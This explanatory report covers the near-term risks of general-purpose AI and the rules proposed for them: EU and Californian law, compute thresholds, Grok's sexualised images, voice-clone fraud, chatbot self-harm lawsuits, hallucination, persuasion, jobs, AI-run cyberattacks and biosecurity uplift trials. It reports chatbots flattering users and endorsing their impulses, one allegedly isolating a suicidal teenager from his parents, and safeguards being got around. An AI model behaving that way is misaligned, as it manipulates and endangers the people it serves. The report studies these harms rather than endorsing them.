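# Near-term risks of general-purpose AI, and the local, national and global rules proposed to manage them

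## What is general-purpose AI, and what kinds of rules can apply to it?

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task rather than just one. Familiar examples are the chatbots and coding assistants that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A person can ask the same chatbot to draft a letter, translate a contract or write a program, and its developer didn't have to choose among those uses in advance. This breadth is most of its appeal, but it also makes the technology harder to regulate, because a student and a fraudster may use the same product. Some of the harms are well documented and others are still mostly forecasts. Authorities from city councils to international bodies have proposed rules for both.

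### From model to product

Engineers train the older kind of AI for a particular job. *General-purpose AI models*, by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a model that identifies faulty components on a production line. A factory can judge that model by counting the faults it misses.

Developers build a general-purpose model without a particular job in mind for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns by predicting pieces of the data from other pieces, so nobody has to label the examples. Engineers call this self-supervision. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected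 examples and with rewards for good answers. To turn the model into a system that people can use, the developer adds other parts. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is a system whose extra software lets the model plan and act, for instance by operating a browser.

Several companies may be involved in one product. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the *provider* of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A *deployer* uses a system in its own work or offers it to others. If a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and an insurer puts the chatbot on its website, three organisations are involved when the chatbot gives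 a wrong answer. A rule therefore has to specify which of them it binds.

A firm that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's rough test, which the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Light customisation uses much less computation than that.

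Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as a broadly capable model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. The definition applies whether the provider releases the model by download or through an online connection, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. The Act distinguishes models from systems for legal certainty, as *Recital 97* explains. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Seventeen had some definition of general-purpose AI or a closely related concept, but only the EU separated models from systems in binding law. Elsewhere it is often unclear whether a rule applies to the company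 that trained the model, the company that sells the product, or both.

"Frontier" is a narrower term than "general-purpose", which refers to the range of tasks a model can do. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is at or near the most capable of its time. A modest chatbot model can be general-purpose without being a frontier model, and a frontier model loses that status when better models overtake it. The EU uses a related term, "systemic risk", for large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models, while Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy, such as lost jobs.

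### Rules for the model and rules for the use

Regulators usually judge a product, such as a lift or a heart monitor, by whether it is safe for the purpose its maker states. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, took a similar approach, sorting AI into risk categories that included "unacceptable", "high-risk" and "limited", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). ChatGPT's popularity surprised the legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). A chatbot that helps with both homework and medical questions does not fit into a single risk category. The Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the final law regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

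The deeper difficulty is that every system built on a model inherits the abilities and weaknesses that the model got from training. If a certain phrasing reliably gets a model to write malicious code, the tutoring app, office assistant and insurer's chatbot built on it will all have that weakness unless their makers each happen to block it. A regulator who inspects only the tutoring app may never think to look for it. In a grimmer example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever the model is available.

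A *model-level rule* places a duty on whoever builds the model. The argument for it is that one repair at the source reaches every product downstream, and the builder is often the only party able to make it. A *use-level rule* binds whoever applies the AI to a purpose. The EU's AI Act now contains both kinds. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists use-level duties to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes, and model-level duties to document the model and summarise its training content. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), of September 2025, is almost purely model-level. MultiState (2025), which tracks American state legislation, called it the first law of its kind because it binds developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than the businesses that use their tools.

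Model-level rules have weaknesses. A developer cannot foresee every use, and the same ability to write a persuasive letter can help a charity or a swindler. A hospital knows far more than a model developer about what could go wrong on its wards. Schwab and colleagues also report an objection from the policy analyst Anton Leicht that countries hosting no frontier developer have little influence over how models are made, and would do better to govern how people deploy them. And if the provider plans to publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, a model-level duty has to apply before publication, since nobody can recall such an *open-weight model* afterwards.

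Enforcement of use-level rules tends to come late. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions targeted what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement therefore "waits on harm". That delay is tolerable for a misleading advertisement but much less so for help with a biological weapon. A reasonable way to choose whom a rule should apply to is to ask who could fix the fault. Only the developer can change what the model learned in training, while only the insurer can make sure that its customers can reach a human.

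### Norms, standards, regulations and who makes them

Rules also differ in how binding they are. A *norm* is a shared expectation that no court enforces. The main example among AI companies is the *safety framework*, a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. A company can abandon a purely voluntary framework without breaking the law, though it may damage its reputation or lose customers.

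A *standard* is a written technical specification of how to do or check something. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American government's standards institute, is looser than an engineering standard but serves a similar purpose. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) describes its recommendation that organisations document how they developed a model, including the copies saved partway through training. Following the framework is optional, but a law or contract can give it legal effect. In the EU, a company that meets a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when Schwab and colleagues closed their survey on 30 July 2026.

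A *regulation*, in the general sense, is a binding rule with an authority that can enforce it. The AI Act qualifies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. (The EU also uses "regulation" as the name for one type of EU law. The AI Act happens to be a regulation in both senses.)

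The same practice can move from one category to another. In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature observes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. The law makes frameworks compulsory for the largest developers and requires them to explain how they take account of national and international standards.

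Rules also come from different levels of government. A city or school district makes *local* rules, and a body such as the California legislature makes *state or provincial* ones. South Korea's 2025 Framework Act on AI is *national*. The EU makes *regional* law, which binds all its member countries. There are far fewer *global* rules. Schwab and colleagues identify one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which several Latin American countries helped negotiate. It covers AI systems in general and places no specific duty on general-purpose models.

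### Training compute as a dividing line

A model-level rule must specify which models it covers. Whether a model "competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks" is hard to check, and the European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it cannot list the tasks. Lawmakers have instead used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

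For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for those the formula overstates the total. A provider can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50%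 utilisation, that makes about 10^23 FLOP.

Three training-compute thresholds matter in current law. The European Commission considers a model probably general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as having systemic risk and brings further duties. California treats a broadly trained, adaptable model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

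Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is ninety times the EU's lower threshold and just short of its upper one. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU presumes it carries systemic risk, but California does not count it as a frontier model. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds all three thresholds. The table compares these examples with four real models, using figures from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The figures for the two GPT models are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and those for the other two come from the developers.

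| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU: general-purpose (10^23) | EU: systemic risk (10^25) | California: frontier (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | above | above | below |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | above | above | below |
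| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | above | below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | above | above | below |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | above | above | above |

The first worked case is less clear-cut than it looks. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and 9 × 10^24 FLOP plus 30% is above the threshold. The count for systemic risk is also cumulative. It includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. Another 10^24 FLOP of such work would bring this model to the threshold.

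Compute is a practical measure because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number, which a company can estimate before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. But it measures effort rather than the ability regulators care about, and the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy". In one of the Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech could use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the lower threshold, and still not be general-purpose. Model size is no better a guide. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes out above 10^23 FLOP, while a model more than six times as large, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, comes out below.

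Changes in how developers improve their models have made the proxy worse. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Post-training counts towards both the European and the Californian totals, but a small, well-chosen amount may add more ability than the same amount of computing spent on pre-training. Computing at the time of use counts towards neither total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. If that is even roughly right, such a model could match one above California's threshold while using only a tenth of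 the training computing set by the EU's upper threshold.

Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and the student gains much of the teacher's skill with little compute. Under the Commission's counting rules, the student's total need not include the compute used to train the teacher.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5, one of the strongest models available when OpenAI released it in 2025, does not meet California's definition of a frontier model. The EU's lower threshold covered many models by mid-2025, when Epoch AI knew of at least 201 at that level, as The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend its systemic-risk threshold when technology requires it, but sets no formula for doing so.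 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26, which would put the second worked case and Llama 3.1-405B below it. In California, the Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

Ansari concludes that thresholds work as a first screen but are not enough on their own, which seems right. The AI Act partly reflects this. A provider with a model above the 10^25 threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

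## What harm do these systems already do to individuals?

Lawmakers set compute thresholds to catch the most capable models, but most of the harm individuals have already suffered comes from more basic abilities, such as editing a photograph, imitating a voice or keeping up a sympathetic conversation. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have counted sexual images with some care, but nobody has a good count of the people who acted on a chatbot's bad medical advice.

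### Sexual images made without consent

Software that undresses people in photographs is older than today's chatbots. Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual images that closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made such images far easier to produce and gave them a much bigger audience. xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. A user could point the account to a photograph of a real woman and ask for her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly.

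Requests for Grok images surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Not all were sexual. But The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users also coached one another on which prompts to use.

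There are two main estimates of the total. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that looked for women and another that judged whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and included men and children. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that proportion to the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that time gives about 3 million.

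The centre's best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less reliable because it rests on 101 pictures in the sample, each standing for about 230 on X. With so few pictures, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, not counting any mistakes in judging age. The centre also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the category is wider than illegal abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more than the sample can support.

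Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a separate count for the research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 Grok images from the week around New Year. Just over half showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women, and 2% of all the images showed people who appeared to be minors. The dates and definitions differ from the centre's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but each count suggests more than a handful of misuses.

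All of these estimates cover public posts only. Grok's app and website let people make sexual images in private, and nobody outside the company can count them. The number of victims is also unknown, because one woman may appear in hundreds of pictures. Particle.news notes in *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* that the centre did not assess consent, so some of the 3 million may show people who asked for the edit or who do not exist. Other tools add to the problem. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes posts on X that invite readers to see a neighbour without clothes, and reports that X blocked research into them by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

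On 8 January, X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The standalone app reportedly kept undressing people in images (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Reuters also found that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

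Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened inquiries within weeks. The British case shows how slow such inquiries can be. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, and it then tested X and Grok with its own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content but had made no finding. A breach could cost X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's data protection regulator also opened a case, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

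The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok and whether it submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

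The case was still undecided more than ten months later, when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. X has faced political consequences for its dealings with the Commission but no penalty over Grok. The €120 million fine often mentioned in connection with Grok was for an earlier matter, misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the American government is backing X's court challenge to that fine. An EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, but nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still reachable in the EU a day later, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

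### Fraud and impersonation

AI helps fraudsters impersonate people their victims trust. This used to take skill, or at least a good command of the victim's language. Language models can now write fluent messages, and cloning software can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

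AI has likewise reduced the work needed for written fraud. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI system researched the target and wrote the email unaided, 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic junk mail had a 12% click rate. The AI system needed almost no human time, so a criminal could use one to send personalised emails to thousands of people.

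Video fakes take more preparation and can bring in more money. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 Internet Crime Report* (2026). Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025. More than 22,000 complaints involved AI, and they accounted for about $893 million, or some 4% of the losses. The rest came from complaints with no known AI component.

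The true AI share is probably higher, because victims who never learn that the voice was synthetic cannot report that AI was used. Many other victims report nothing. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, tried to correct for underreporting in *Protecting Older Consumers 2023–2024* (2024). Consumers had reported about $10 billion in fraud losses for 2023, but the agency estimated the real amount at between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion, depending on how much fraud goes unreported. Because the range for all fraud is so wide, any precise total for AI fraud is doubtful.

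Much of this fraud reaches people through advertising. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of adverts and billions of views in the EU, but it does not count the AI-made adverts separately or estimate losses. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's suggested remedies, such as verifying advertisers and sharing warnings with banks, would work equally well against scams that involve no AI.

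### Emotional dependence and self-harm

Chatbots are available at any hour, and one that agrees too readily can reinforce a dangerous idea in someone who is in distress. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable over a long conversation.

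In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI then had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

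About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide each year, according to the government's household survey, so any service this large will have many users in crisis. The 1.2 million figure therefore can't be read as a count of people harmed, and some of them may have got help. The figures depend on OpenAI's own definitions and detection software, and they leave out what happened to anyone afterwards. They do show that how a chatbot handles these conversations matters to a very large number of people, even if it rarely goes wrong.

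Several families have sued over harm they believe chatbots caused. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

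The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them and discussed suicide methods with him, while OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its protections, and that it had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California the same month, four of them over suicides. Such complaints contain chat logs that researchers would otherwise never see, but each side selects from the logs, and no one can know from a single case what would have happened without the chatbot. New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots.

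Experiments can make that comparison, though for ethical reasons not with suicide as the outcome. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. After four weeks, the differences between the assigned groups were small. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones did. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The experiment also had no comparison group that used no chatbot.

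A chatbot built for therapy can help people. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to a therapy chatbot called Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. Depression symptoms improved by 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations more in the Therabot group, a large effect. However, comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look more effective. Staff also watched the conversations and could step in, supervision that a teenager talking to a general-purpose chatbot at night does not have.

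### False information and bad advice

A language model produces likely text, which can be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests make this worse, because an answer of "I don't know" earns no credit while a guess might. The errors are hard to spot because they are as fluent as the correct answers.

When people ask AI models for medical advice, errors may come more from the conversation than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group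 using its usual sources, such as a search engine. Many left out important symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion among several. A developer that tested only the model would have missed this problem. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Courts offer the clearest record, because opposing lawyers and judges look up citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of decisions that deal with material invented by AI, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Specialised products reduce the problem but don't remove it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Charlotin's list omits errors that nobody caught and bad advice that never reached a court, such as a chatbot's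 answer that leads a tenant to give up a valid claim.

Public bodies have published similar errors. New York City's chatbot for businesses told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, both of which are illegal there, as The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its A$440,000 fee in 2025 after its report for the employment department was found to contain invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. No country publishes a count of such failures, and the known cases come mostly from journalists and academics who happened to check.

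### Persuasion and jobs

Chatbots can also change people's political opinions, at least in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it well raised the effect by up to 27%, considerably more than personalising the message did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The effect in real campaigns is likely to be smaller, because these participants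 had already agreed to talk to the chatbot, while campaigns have to get people's attention first.

Some evidence suggests that AI is reducing job opportunities for young workers, but it is disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The study allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but the period also included a sharp rise in interest rates and a slump in technology hiring. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours above 2%. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff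 and McCrory, 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but a barely statistically significant drop of about 14% in the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations. The studies are compatible if employers are hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff, which would hurt young people well before it showed up in averages across all workers.

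### What incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI harm. One of them, the AI Incident Database, whose editors group press reports and other submissions by event, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Many more people used AI in 2025 and journalists paid it more attention, so the count could have risen even if every system had become somewhat safer.

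Incident totals are also an unreliable measure of harm because entries vary widely in scale. The monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects incidents from the news, largely automatically. One machine-written entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers around 3 million pictures but counts the same in a yearly total as an entry for one lawyer's invented citation. Harms that embarrass the victim or that nobody notices, such as a private sexual image or a wrong dose, are less likely to get an entry.

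The incident databases are more useful for studying cases than for calculating how often harm occurs. An entry can show that a type of failure has happened outside the laboratory, which product was involved and what happened. A cluster of similar entries can help a regulator decide what to investigate. To calculate a rate of harm, the regulator would also need to know how many people used the product without trouble, and usually only the company has that number.

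## What larger-scale dangers do current systems pose?

Most entries in the incident databases concern harm to one person or one organisation. General-purpose AI could also contribute to much larger harm by helping criminals break into many computer networks at once, helping someone make a biological weapon, or taking damaging actions that nobody asked for. Criminals and spies already use AI to attack computers, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack in which AI helped, so the evidence on that danger comes from experiments.

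### Cyberattacks

A hacker has to choose a target, find a weakness in its software or staff, get in, widen that access and find something worth stealing or damaging. Language models can speed up nearly all of this work. They can sift public information about thousands of possible targets, check each for known flaws, write and correct code, draft convincing emails and sort stolen files by value. A criminal can also run many agents on these steps at once.

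Anthropic described an early case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The agent also made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

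*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed an increase in such attacks since September, with victims in several sectors. Attackers were taking software that security professionals had designed for authorised practice attacks and running it on cheap open-weight models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers. The agency found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations have less time to install routine updates before someone exploits the weaknesses those updates fix.

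Figures from Japan suggest a steep rise in breaches by unauthorised access. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of such breaches in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but a breach notice rarely shows which tools the intruder used. Reports can also outnumber break-ins, because a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

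People are also finding flaws in software much faster. Public records gained more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has barely changed, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to around 1,400. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials had not seen exploitation rise in step with discovery by early November. Exploitation often takes months to come to light, so it is too early to tell whether it has kept pace.

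Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends largely on how quickly defenders install fixes. A software maker can search its own code with AI before release, and one fix can protect every customer. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed out that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Over time, these fixes should leave attackers fewer flaws to find.

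A security patch protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned of a coming "patch wave" of urgent updates (The Record's *Ollie Whitehouse*). Defenders have to keep up with all of them, because an intruder needs only one gap. Northern Ireland's cyber security agency expects attackers to benefit in the near term and sees strong potential for defence later (NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*). That seems plausible for a large company that can update its systems within hours, but the later benefit may never reach a hospital or small council with old software that nobody maintains.

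Tests suggest that the attackers' tools will improve further. A result from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, prompted the NCSC to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. Two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the designers had planted no weaknesses, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A simulation can show that a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, but not how often it would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

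### Biological weapons

An uplift study measures how much more people can do with an AI system than with the tools they already have. Researchers usually give all participants the same task and randomly assign them to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone. If 25% succeed without the model and 50% succeed with it, the uplift is twofold. The starting point matters as much as the ratio, since a rise from one success in a thousand to two is also twofold. The result also depends on whether the participants are novices or trained biologists, and on whether the developer has switched off the model's refusals. The most important choice is whether participants write a plan or carry out the work in a laboratory.

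Models help a good deal with written work. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert results. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

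A laboratory trial gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, which ran from June to August 2025. Participants attempted physical tasks, such as growing cells, that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

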